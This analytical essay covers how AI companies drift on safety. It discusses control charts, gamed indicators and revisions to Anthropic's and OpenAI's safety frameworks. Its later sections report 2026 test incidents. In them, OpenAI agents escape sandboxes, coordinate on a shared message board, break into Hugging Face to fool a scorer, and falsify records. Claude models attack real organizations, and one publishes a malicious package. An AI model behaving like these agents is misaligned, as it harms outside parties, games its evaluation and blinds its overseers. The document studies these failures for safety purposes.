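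The split also prevents the opposite mistake. In one of Krasnovsky's test runs, 20 of 120 attempts, or 16.67%, were retries. When he lowered the limit from 50% to 20%, the distance to it along the current direction fell from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software's behavior had not changed. There was one retry for every five first attempts, a ratio that could have grown fivefold before reaching the old limit but only by a quarter before reaching the new one. Someone who saw only the shorter distance might have blamed the engineers for a drop caused by the new limit.

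#### Results so far

Krasnovsky tested the method on eight recorded runs of a demonstration application, during which he deliberately caused failures and split, replaced and merged components, as real developers do. An observer that kept using the original list of components could assess only 129 of 362 cases and reached 48 wrong conclusions about whether the system was within its limits. An observer with an up-to-date record of which new components had replaced which old ones could assess 304 cases, all correctly.

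A simpler observer that tracked plain percentages did equally well when it used the same record. The improvement therefore came from keeping measurements comparable as the software changed, which a company could do without the geometry. If it merges two tools or redefines what counts as a check, it should record how the old numbers correspond to the new ones. When the correspondence is unknown, Krasnovsky's method gives no assessment, which is better than mistaking a gap in the data for stability.

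The direction of movement distinguished two runs that had the same retry share of 16.67% and the same limit of 50%. The share had been rising in one and falling in the other. However, only about two thirds of the reports included both direction and limits.

In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processor use among 11 components and compared two ways of detecting the change, one using ratios and the other using plain shares. Both detected all 250 shifts. The ratio method was earlier in 207 cases and later in three, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. It also raised slightly more false alarms, nine compared with six, in 250 runs without a shift. With a stricter threshold, the two methods raised the same number of false alarms, and the ratio method still led by about 39 seconds. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of using ratios from that of other choices in the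 calculation.

None of this shows that the method prevents failures. Krasnovsky set the retry limits himself and has not yet tested whether crossing them makes a service fail. In another system he mentions, service limits were violated for less time when intervention came earlier, but the reduction was inconclusive. The method also leaves out organizational pressure, so an AI company using it could see that human review is falling but not whether the cause is a rival's launch or a better classifier.

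### A control chart for waived checks

The distance to a limit varies by chance from month to month, so a company needs a way to tell when there is a real trend. Factories have long used control charts for this. A control chart compares each new measurement with a fixed baseline and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would likely produce.

Suppose teams usually waive 10% of the planned checks for a feature, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from month to month. A common rule sets the alarm three standard deviations above the baseline, at 16%. If practice is steady and the variation follows a normal distribution, the share of checks waived will exceed 16% by chance in about one month out of 741. Now suppose the share starts rising by half a percentage point a month. Ignoring random variation, it won't exceed 16% until month 13.

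An exponentially weighted moving average detects slow changes sooner because it accumulates evidence from many months. S. W. Roberts described charts of this type in 1959, and Krasnovsky points to them as a standard tool for small or gradual shifts. With a weight of 0.2, each month's average is 20% of the new measurement plus 80% of the previous average:

*A*ₜ = 0.2*x*ₜ + 0.8*A*ₜ₋₁.

The average varies much less than the monthly figures. Its standard deviation settles at 2 × √(0.2/1.8), or about 0.67 points, so three standard deviations above the baseline is 12%. The table shows the same drift, again without random variation.

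| Month | Checks waived | Weighted average | Rise over the previous three months' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5% | 10.5% | 1 point |
| 7 | 13.5% | 11.9% | 1 point |
| 8 | 14.0% | 12.3% | 1 point |
| 12 | 16.0% | 14.1% | 1 point |
| 13 | 16.5% | 14.6% | 1 point |
| 24 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 1 point |

The weighted average passes 12% in month 8, five months before any single month passes 16%. The lead would be smaller with real data, because random variation would push a single month above 16% by month 9 about half the time, while the weighted average would typically pass 12% in month 7 or 8. A lead of a month or two is still useful if the company ships a new version every month.

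The last column shows the result of comparing each month only with the recent past. From the third month on, the figure is always 1 point above the average of the previous three months. Chance alone would make that comparison vary by about 2.3 points, so a 1-point rise would not stand out. After two years, teams waive more than twice as many checks as at the start, but the comparison still shows a 1-point rise. The baseline has moved with the waivers, as it did when Alaska Airlines based each extension of its greasing interval on the previous interval.

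A weighted average can have the same problem if somebody keeps resetting its baseline. In the example, the average for the first year is 13.25%. If a manager makes that the new baseline and keeps the same alarm rule, the alarm threshold rises from 12% to 15.25%. A company sometimes has good reason to reset a baseline, for instance after a new product replaces the old one, but it should keep the original baseline on the chart so that the total movement stays visible.

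The company also needs to justify the original baseline. If teams were already waiving too many checks when the company started counting, that level will look normal on the chart. The company should choose the baseline by asking which checks it can safely skip, and use past data mainly to estimate random variation.

Drift is harder to detect when a company runs few checks. If a company planned 225 checks a month and waived each with a probability of 10%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 2 points in the monthly waiver rate. With only 50 checks, the standard deviation would be about 4.2 points, and the alarm threshold for the weighted average would rise to about 14.2%. The same drift would then trigger the alarm in month 13 instead of month 8. A company with few checks could pool several similar features, though a steady feature might then hide drift in another.

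### Gaming the indicators

People can improve a marker without improving safety, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a team plans 100 checks for a release and waives 16 of them, or 16%. If it decides that ten of the waived checks were unnecessary and removes them from the plan, it has waived 6 of 90, or 6.7%, but it has still run the same 84 checks. A company can notice this by tracking the number of completed checks alongside the percentage waived and by recording every check removed from the plan.

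Other markers have similar loopholes. An agent can combine fifty commands into one script, and all fifty then count as reviewed after a single approval. A team can call a release a minor update if minor updates need fewer days of testing. If the company counts the accounts an agent can reach, someone can replace five narrow accounts with one broad one, which lowers the count but increases the possible damage.

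For planted instructions, the main danger is that developers train or adjust the agent on the same attacks that testers use. Apollo Research avoided this in its work on auto mode by keeping one set of attacks secret. Anthropic's strengthened classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. It also missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A company that tests every release needs a steady supply of new attacks, since developers learn something from each result even if they never see the attacks.

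It also helps if the people who collect a number don't depend on it for a launch or a bonus. They can recheck a random sample by hand, for example by verifying whether the stated reasons for fifty waived checks were true.

### The cost of false alarms

Staff learn to dismiss an alarm that goes off too often. False alarms alone could quickly use up auto mode's limit of twenty blocked actions. Used alone, the classifier's fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so a session with only harmless actions would reach the limit after about 235 of them on average. Adding the second stage lowers the rate to 0.4% and raises that average to about 5,000, but the classifier then misses more dangerous actions.

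The same tradeoff applies to control charts. A company that tracks six markers for each of ten features has 60 charts. If each has a single-month alarm at three standard deviations, chance alone will set one off about once a year. At two standard deviations, the company would get about 16 false alarms a year. It might accept that many if checking an alarm takes an hour, but probably not if every alarm delays a launch.

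One solution is to use two alarm levels, a lower one that prompts an investigation and a higher one that requires a decision about the release under rules the company has already set. Investigators should record what they find each time, even when they conclude that the alarm was false. If they conclude this ten times in a row on a chart that should give a false alarm once in decades, either the chart is badly calibrated or the staff have begun to explain away real movement. A second team can review the ten cases to find out which.

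## Telling drift from learning when a company rewrites its safety rules

A company that sets its own safety limits can also rewrite them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Five of them appeared between February and July 2026. The July version was still current on 2 December, when the policy's web page was last updated (Anthropic, 2026).

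A company may revise its safety rules often because it is learning. If it wrote them for chatbots, it should have learned something from three years of building agents. But competition could also lead to frequent revisions that gradually weaken the rules, and an organization that drifts this way usually has a reason for each step. Outsiders therefore need evidence beyond the company's stated reasons to tell drift from learning.

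### Four mechanisms and a proposed test

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Barkett, Kimpton, Graham and Kundgol, suggests where to look for drift. They studied the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and found four mechanisms that they also see at AI companies.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to wait have to prove there is a danger. Boeing modified the 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It added software called MCAS to compensate for larger engines, then gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing judged each change acceptable. At AI companies, the pressure comes from commercial rivals and competition between the United States and China.

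Success can falsely reassure an AI company, much as it did Alaska Airlines. When a model passes its tests and nothing goes wrong after release, the company becomes more confident in both the model and the tests.

Vaughan found structural secrecy at NASA. It also contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had long handled small faults without reporting them for analysis. At AI companies, a safety team may document a problem but lack the authority to change a release.

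The last mechanism is weakened oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally supervised, and AI companies similarly write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks.

This describes AI companies reasonably well, but it can't show that they are drifting, since many organizations work under pressure and never have a major accident. Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence also fits "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They add that AI failures are harder to define and measure than those of an O-ring, which engineers could inspect. AI companies also know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. In addition, the paper partly treats companies and states as the same kind of case.

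To distinguish learning from eroding standards, Barkett and colleagues propose looking at what happened before each revision. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If standards are eroding, revisions should follow competitive events, procedures should become more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become more entrenched. They have not run this test. They also expect that a company that is learning will qualify or strengthen its thresholds, which is harder to check because a qualification can make a threshold easier to avoid.

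### Ten changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

The public record is long enough for a rough trial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of revisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's equivalent policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* covers changes announced in August 2026. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

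The table counts a change as stricter if the company has to do more or act sooner, and looser if it may do less or act later. Each row covers one change, because most revisions contain several.

| Date | Change | Company's stated reason | What came before | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2024 | Anthropic extends the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six | The old interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" | Evaluations finished three days late | Looser |
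| Mar. 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that could greatly help state weapons programs | To clarify which capabilities "would require enhanced safeguards" | No event given | Stricter |
| Apr. 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape" | Press reports of shorter safety testing | Looser |
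| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats "do not warrant protection against either group" of insiders | The standard took effect that month | Looser |
| Feb. 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "a collective action problem" | A threshold had become hard to rule out; governments had been slow to act | Looser |
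| Feb. 2026 | Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months | An earlier report was "useful for our internal understanding" | A trial report in May 2025 | Stricter |
| Apr. 2026 | Anthropic defines what it means by AI doubling the rate of progress | Its "language could be clarified" | Comments from readers | Neither |
| Apr. 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews | None | No event given | Stricter |
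| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for AI-accelerated research | The threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" | Discussion of the definition | Looser |
| Aug. 2026 | OpenAI requires new monitoring when it trains its most capable models | Two developments "underscored the growing risks" | The Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra | Stricter |

Five changes loosen the rules, four tighten them and one does neither. The totals mean little, because losing a central pledge counts the same as giving a trust a new power. The test depends on how the changes relate to the events before them.

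OpenAI's new monitoring fits the learning explanation best. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it checks every token, or fragment of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It also adds about 20% to the computing power required, a large increase for a company trying to outpace rivals.

Even this case is complicated. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had reportedly broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The monitoring is also separate from the full rewrite of the framework that OpenAI announced the same day, and the new framework could be stricter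 or looser.

The best evidence for drift is the growing role of competitors in the rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the think tank GovAI, traces this change at Anthropic. The 2023 policy allowed looser safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version also allowed them if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By February 2026, the behavior of other companies had become the main argument for the new policy, and OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors. Barkett and colleagues predict this entrenchment under drift.

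Under its clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm before adjusting its requirements. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, so how much they restrain it depends on its own judgment.

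The rest of the April 2025 revision shows signs of both learning and drift. OpenAI added research on models that deliberately underperform in tests and promised separate reports on its safeguards. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, which made tests for political disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, describes the new structure as more sensible but says it commits OpenAI to little, because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

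#### When competition is a safety reason

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the most important case and the hardest to classify as drift or learning. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) said it abandoned this approach because its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone.

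The uncertainty about tests is new safety information, so it fits the learning explanation. The argument about competitors fits both learning and drift. Anthropic says that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. If that is right, a rival's behavior does affect which rule is safest. But every company in a race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they will all loosen their rules. The proposed test cannot distinguish a sound use of this argument from a convenient one.

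Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The rewrite therefore changed the written limit but not current practice.

#### Rules that change as they begin to matter

Four of the five looser changes were to rules that Anthropic had just missed, was about to apply, or was getting close to, and the test does not take this into account. Anthropic extended the evaluation interval from three months to six after missing the three-month deadline by three days. It removed some insiders from its security standard the month the standard took effect. It dropped the pledge two weeks after reporting difficulty ruling out a threshold, and it narrowed the replacement threshold four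 months before declaring that it had met it.

This looks like a company relaxing its rules as they become burdensome, but people also notice flaws in a rule when they first try to follow it. In dated notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the three-day delay produced better evaluations and the longer interval would prevent rushed ones. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse. The case for learning would be stronger if Anthropic had shown that testing half as often caught just as many problems.

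### Why ten changes cannot settle the question

Only two of the ten changes have a stated reason that refers to competitors, and both loosened the rules. Two changes picked at random from the table would both be looser 22% of the time, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The rows also aren't independent, since two come from the same February 2026 document.

Eight of the ten changes are Anthropic's. Anthropic keeps a detailed log, so it supplies most of the evidence critics can use against it. A company that revised its rules quietly would look steadier. A fuller trial would include revisions by smaller developers and by Google DeepMind, which adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first version.

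Competitive events are also so common that most revisions will closely follow one by chance. Suppose rivals launch an important model every three weeks on average, at random times. The chance of at least one launch in the 30 days before any given date is then 1 − *e*^(−30/21), or about 76%. A researcher who finds that three quarters of revisions came within 30 days after a rival's launch has found nothing unusual. A more useful test would compare how often rivals launch models in the weeks before revisions with how often they do so in other weeks.

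The coder's expectations can also bias the result. Someone who suspects drift can call the July 2026 change looser, while someone who trusts Anthropic can call it a clarification. To reduce this bias, one person could judge whether each change loosens or tightens the rules without knowing its date, and another could list the events that preceded it without knowing that judgment. Some changes will still fit neither drift nor learning. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet a European code of practice.

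### A threshold that changes meaning as a company approaches it

A company can weaken a threshold without removing it from its framework by deciding what the threshold means when a model gets close to it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened.

Under Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic would then have to publicly explain how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

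Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one. A model now had to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April, Anthropic explained that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, two years of progress in one is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive long before progress became twice as fast, since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

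The July revision addressed whether AI tools count as doubling the pace of progress if they only keep it steady when it would otherwise have halved. Anthropic decided that they don't, because it wanted to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. Each definition is defensible, but changing it three times in five months makes it hard for outsiders to know when the original definition would have triggered a warning.

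Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing. It said the decision reflected its overall pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not anything it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements can both be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. The July definition covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects.

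This episode counts against the simplest version of the drift account, in which a company keeps redefining a threshold to avoid admitting it has reached it. Anthropic did make the declaration, though it may have come late, since METR had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold.

The earlier rewrite may have made that admission easier. Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive in the old policy, under which declaring a high threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such a declaration now mainly triggers an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, along with several goals for security and monitoring. Anthropic has to delay a model only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. When a threshold has lighter consequences, the public gets more honest information,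 but the policy restrains the company less.

OpenAI handled Astra differently, acting on an uncertain result instead of waiting for proof. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level of hacking ability, and slowed the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. But it announced the rewrite of its framework between those two dates, so the Critical threshold may mean something different for the next model.

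### Rules that begin at public release

A threshold can also fail because it doesn't cover the place where the risk arises. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at its High level, but requires them during development only for models at the Critical level above it. A High-level model can therefore do a great deal of work inside the company before all the safeguards planned for its release to customers are in place.

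In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned that employees can misuse an internal model, that the model can act against the company's wishes, and that thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argued from public documents that companies used unreleased models, largely without monitoring, to write security-critical code and analyze safety tests.

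In the autumn of 2026, people giving these warnings could cite actual incidents. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, October 2026). He suggested that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some of the year's incidents, but did not name one. OpenAI had acknowledged deliberately turning safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had acknowledged that its models ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

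OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced some safeguards during a test to measure the full risk of cyberattacks. This is a good reason, because a model that refuses every dangerous request would reveal little about what it can do. But it isn't a reason to go without monitoring, which can run without stopping the model from trying. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the new monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what that model could do. In Rasmussen's terms, the company had misjudged where the boundary was.

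If a framework never covered internal use, that gap is not drift. The risk can still grow while the text stays the same, because companies do more of their work with models that the rules barely cover. A strict release policy can widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months, and argues that such delays need to apply to development and internal deployment too.

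Both companies have begun to close the gap, which is evidence of learning. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, as well as other internal models if Anthropic decides they pose significantly greater risks than the ones it has already analyzed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring. These rules still depend heavily on the company recognizing a dangerous model early, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face breach.

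### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Critics of the drift account can object that researchers find drift because they start from accidents. After a disaster, investigators search the records for small compromises, and they would probably find some at any large organization. Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. They chose their three disasters because their records are unusually complete, and they say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

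Suppose 100 companies work under similar pressure and ten have a serious accident, all after years of small cutbacks. If 60 of the other 90 made similar cutbacks, a company that cut back had a 14% chance of an accident (10 in 70). If only five of them did, the chance was 67% (10 in 15). Investigators who studied only the ten accidents could not tell these two situations apart.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Sedlar, Irwin, Martin and Roberts of 33 studies. It found consistent evidence of normalized deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, so the pattern is unlikely to be limited to NASA or a few famous disasters. But the review examined how researchers had applied the concept, so it favored places where someone already suspected the problem. It can't show how many organizations made similar cutbacks without an accident.

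Making predictions before the outcome is known avoids the problem of hindsight. Anthropic has made this easier by publishing commitments that depend on its rivals. For example, it promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their protections and delay its own models until it has done so. If this happens and Anthropic accepts a costly delay, the prediction based on the drift account will have been wrong. The account will look stronger if Anthropic instead keeps finding new reasons to doubt its rivals' evidence.

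Anthropic's published safety goals offer a smaller test. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence of learning, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result. Outsiders would learn more from a missed goal, because they could see whether the company kept the goal or lowered it.

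It would also count against drift if companies tightened their rules after a rival's launch as often as they loosened them, or if they restored a safeguard once the competitive reason for dropping it had gone. Fewer near misses after a rule was relaxed would be further evidence against it, provided staff still reported them as reliably. Supporters of the drift account have to accept such findings as evidence against it, because the account cannot be tested if they dismiss every stricter rule as public relations and count every looser one as erosion.

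OpenAI's rewrite is a good opportunity for such a prediction. Before comparing the old and new frameworks, researchers could write down what they would expect from learning and from drift for a model as capable as Astra. If OpenAI is learning, such a model would still need safeguards during development, or OpenAI would publish test results showing why it doesn't. If OpenAI is drifting, the new framework would have a higher threshold or a broader exception for rivals' releases, without new evidence that the old rule was too strict.

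## Warning signs that came before the 2026 agent incidents

A company's published rules show only the decisions it makes in public. Most decisions in Rasmussen's model are smaller, such as whether to stop a test after a strange alert, and outsiders rarely hear about them. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is an exception, because six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke in, the company published an account, with dates, of what its staff had seen beforehand.

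Readers can judge the warning signs more fairly by taking them in order and asking who saw each one, what they thought it meant, and what would have brought it to someone able to act. The signs that mattered are easy to pick out once the outcome is known.

### Fifty-four days at OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Their agents worked in isolated environments called sandboxes. Most agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, and many were supposed to have no internet access. But they shared a server that supplied approved software.

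Some tasks were impossible by mistake, for instance because a file was missing. On 12 May, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and replied, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain what it concluded.

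On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the test and recognized that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorized administrator account. Over two days they removed the agents' shared login, closed the known route to administrator control and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. The leaders in charge did not know about the board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

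Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again, and by the next afternoon they had a new message board. The repair had closed one route without changing the models' tendency to look for others, a weakness it shared with NASA's repeated fixes to the O-rings.

From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own programs on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew the source, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

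OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, 22 days after on-call staff let the June run continue. It concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which investigators connected to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company was unaware of the breach for a week.

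### An AcciMap of the missed signals

Rasmussen developed a chart called an AcciMap for reconstructing accidents like this. It sorts decisions and conditions by level, from government at the top through management and staff to equipment at the bottom, and uses arrows to show how they affected one another. The table below is a simplified version without arrows or a government level.

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

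| Level | Signal | What people seem to have taken it to mean | What would have carried it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An intrusion, July | An unusually automated attack by someone unknown | A warning from OpenAI about its agents' earlier escapes |
| OpenAI executives | Employees' emails about monitoring, months earlier | A possible delay to releases | Someone outside the release schedule who could require monitoring |
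| Leaders of the July response | A hijacked server, 5 July | A break-in to repair before testing resumed | The findings of 27 June, and advice from alignment researchers |
| On-call staff | An alert traced to agents exchanging messages, 27 June | No reason to stop the run | A rule that such contact between isolated agents stops a run |
| An internal team | Message-board use and disallowed internet access, late May | Not public | A named person who had to receive and answer such reports |
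| Automated monitoring | Agents' written reasoning during the July tests | Nothing, because the monitors didn't cover these tests | Extending the existing monitors to them |

The third column is partly inference, because OpenAI describes what people did more fully than what they thought. The last column lists plausible remedies, but nobody can be sure any of them would have prevented the breach.

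Warnings at NASA grew weaker as they were passed up to management, but at OpenAI some of the information seems not to have been passed on at all. The responders correctly identified the message board in June, but the leaders didn't have that finding when they decided in July what to repair. OpenAI published two documents on 26 August that differ slightly on how much this mattered. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "should have" done so.

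The advice of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable at the time. ExploitGym asks models to break into software, so an alert about hacking during the test could look like the test working as intended. To judge the decision fairly, outsiders would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Suppose one alert in 200 comes before a breach. Stopping the run for half a day after every alert would then delay testing by a total of 100 days for each breach prevented. That might be worthwhile for a breach like this one, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell.

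OpenAI says its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says it made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Staff had recognized the message board two weeks before the breach, and an internal team had seen signs of it more than six weeks before, so better detection would have helped only if whoever received the warning next had acted on it.

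When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found another warning sign. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the breach, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and the training process had sometimes rewarded them for it. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A company that tracks such behavior needs to count the severe cases separately, because the total can hide an increase in them.

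### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them took part in the attack.

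More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack soon after it began, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Most had been given impossible problems and had already found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not include that check.

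METR concluded that the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. This makes the June decision more important, because the responders had already seen the contact between agents that later made the attack so effective. METR's conclusion also means that a company that tests one agent at a time could underestimate what a group can do.

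The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of them appeared to be small experiments, but METR could not rule out that it had missed others. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR and OpenAI may be describing different logs. If agents get better at altering records, investigators will find it harder to reconstruct the next incident.

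METR could not establish who at OpenAI knew what, because its agreement with the company excluded OpenAI's response, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the events in training before 26 June. The timeline of staff decisions therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

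OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data. It acknowledges that its desire not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. Despite these constraints, the investigators saw far more raw evidence than outsiders usually do.

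### Anthropic's incidents and a second look at the evidence

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

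According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open. Neither company knew, although either could have caught the problem by testing the connection or reading the logs. Rasmussen had warned that layered safeguards can hide such lapses.

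Anthropic's transcripts already contained warning signs. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and in each run it eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which fifteen real systems downloaded and ran.

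Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Testing whether each environment could reach the internet would have taken much less effort and been more reliable. Reading samples of logs works well for finding common near misses, but finding rare ones requires checking the safeguard directly.

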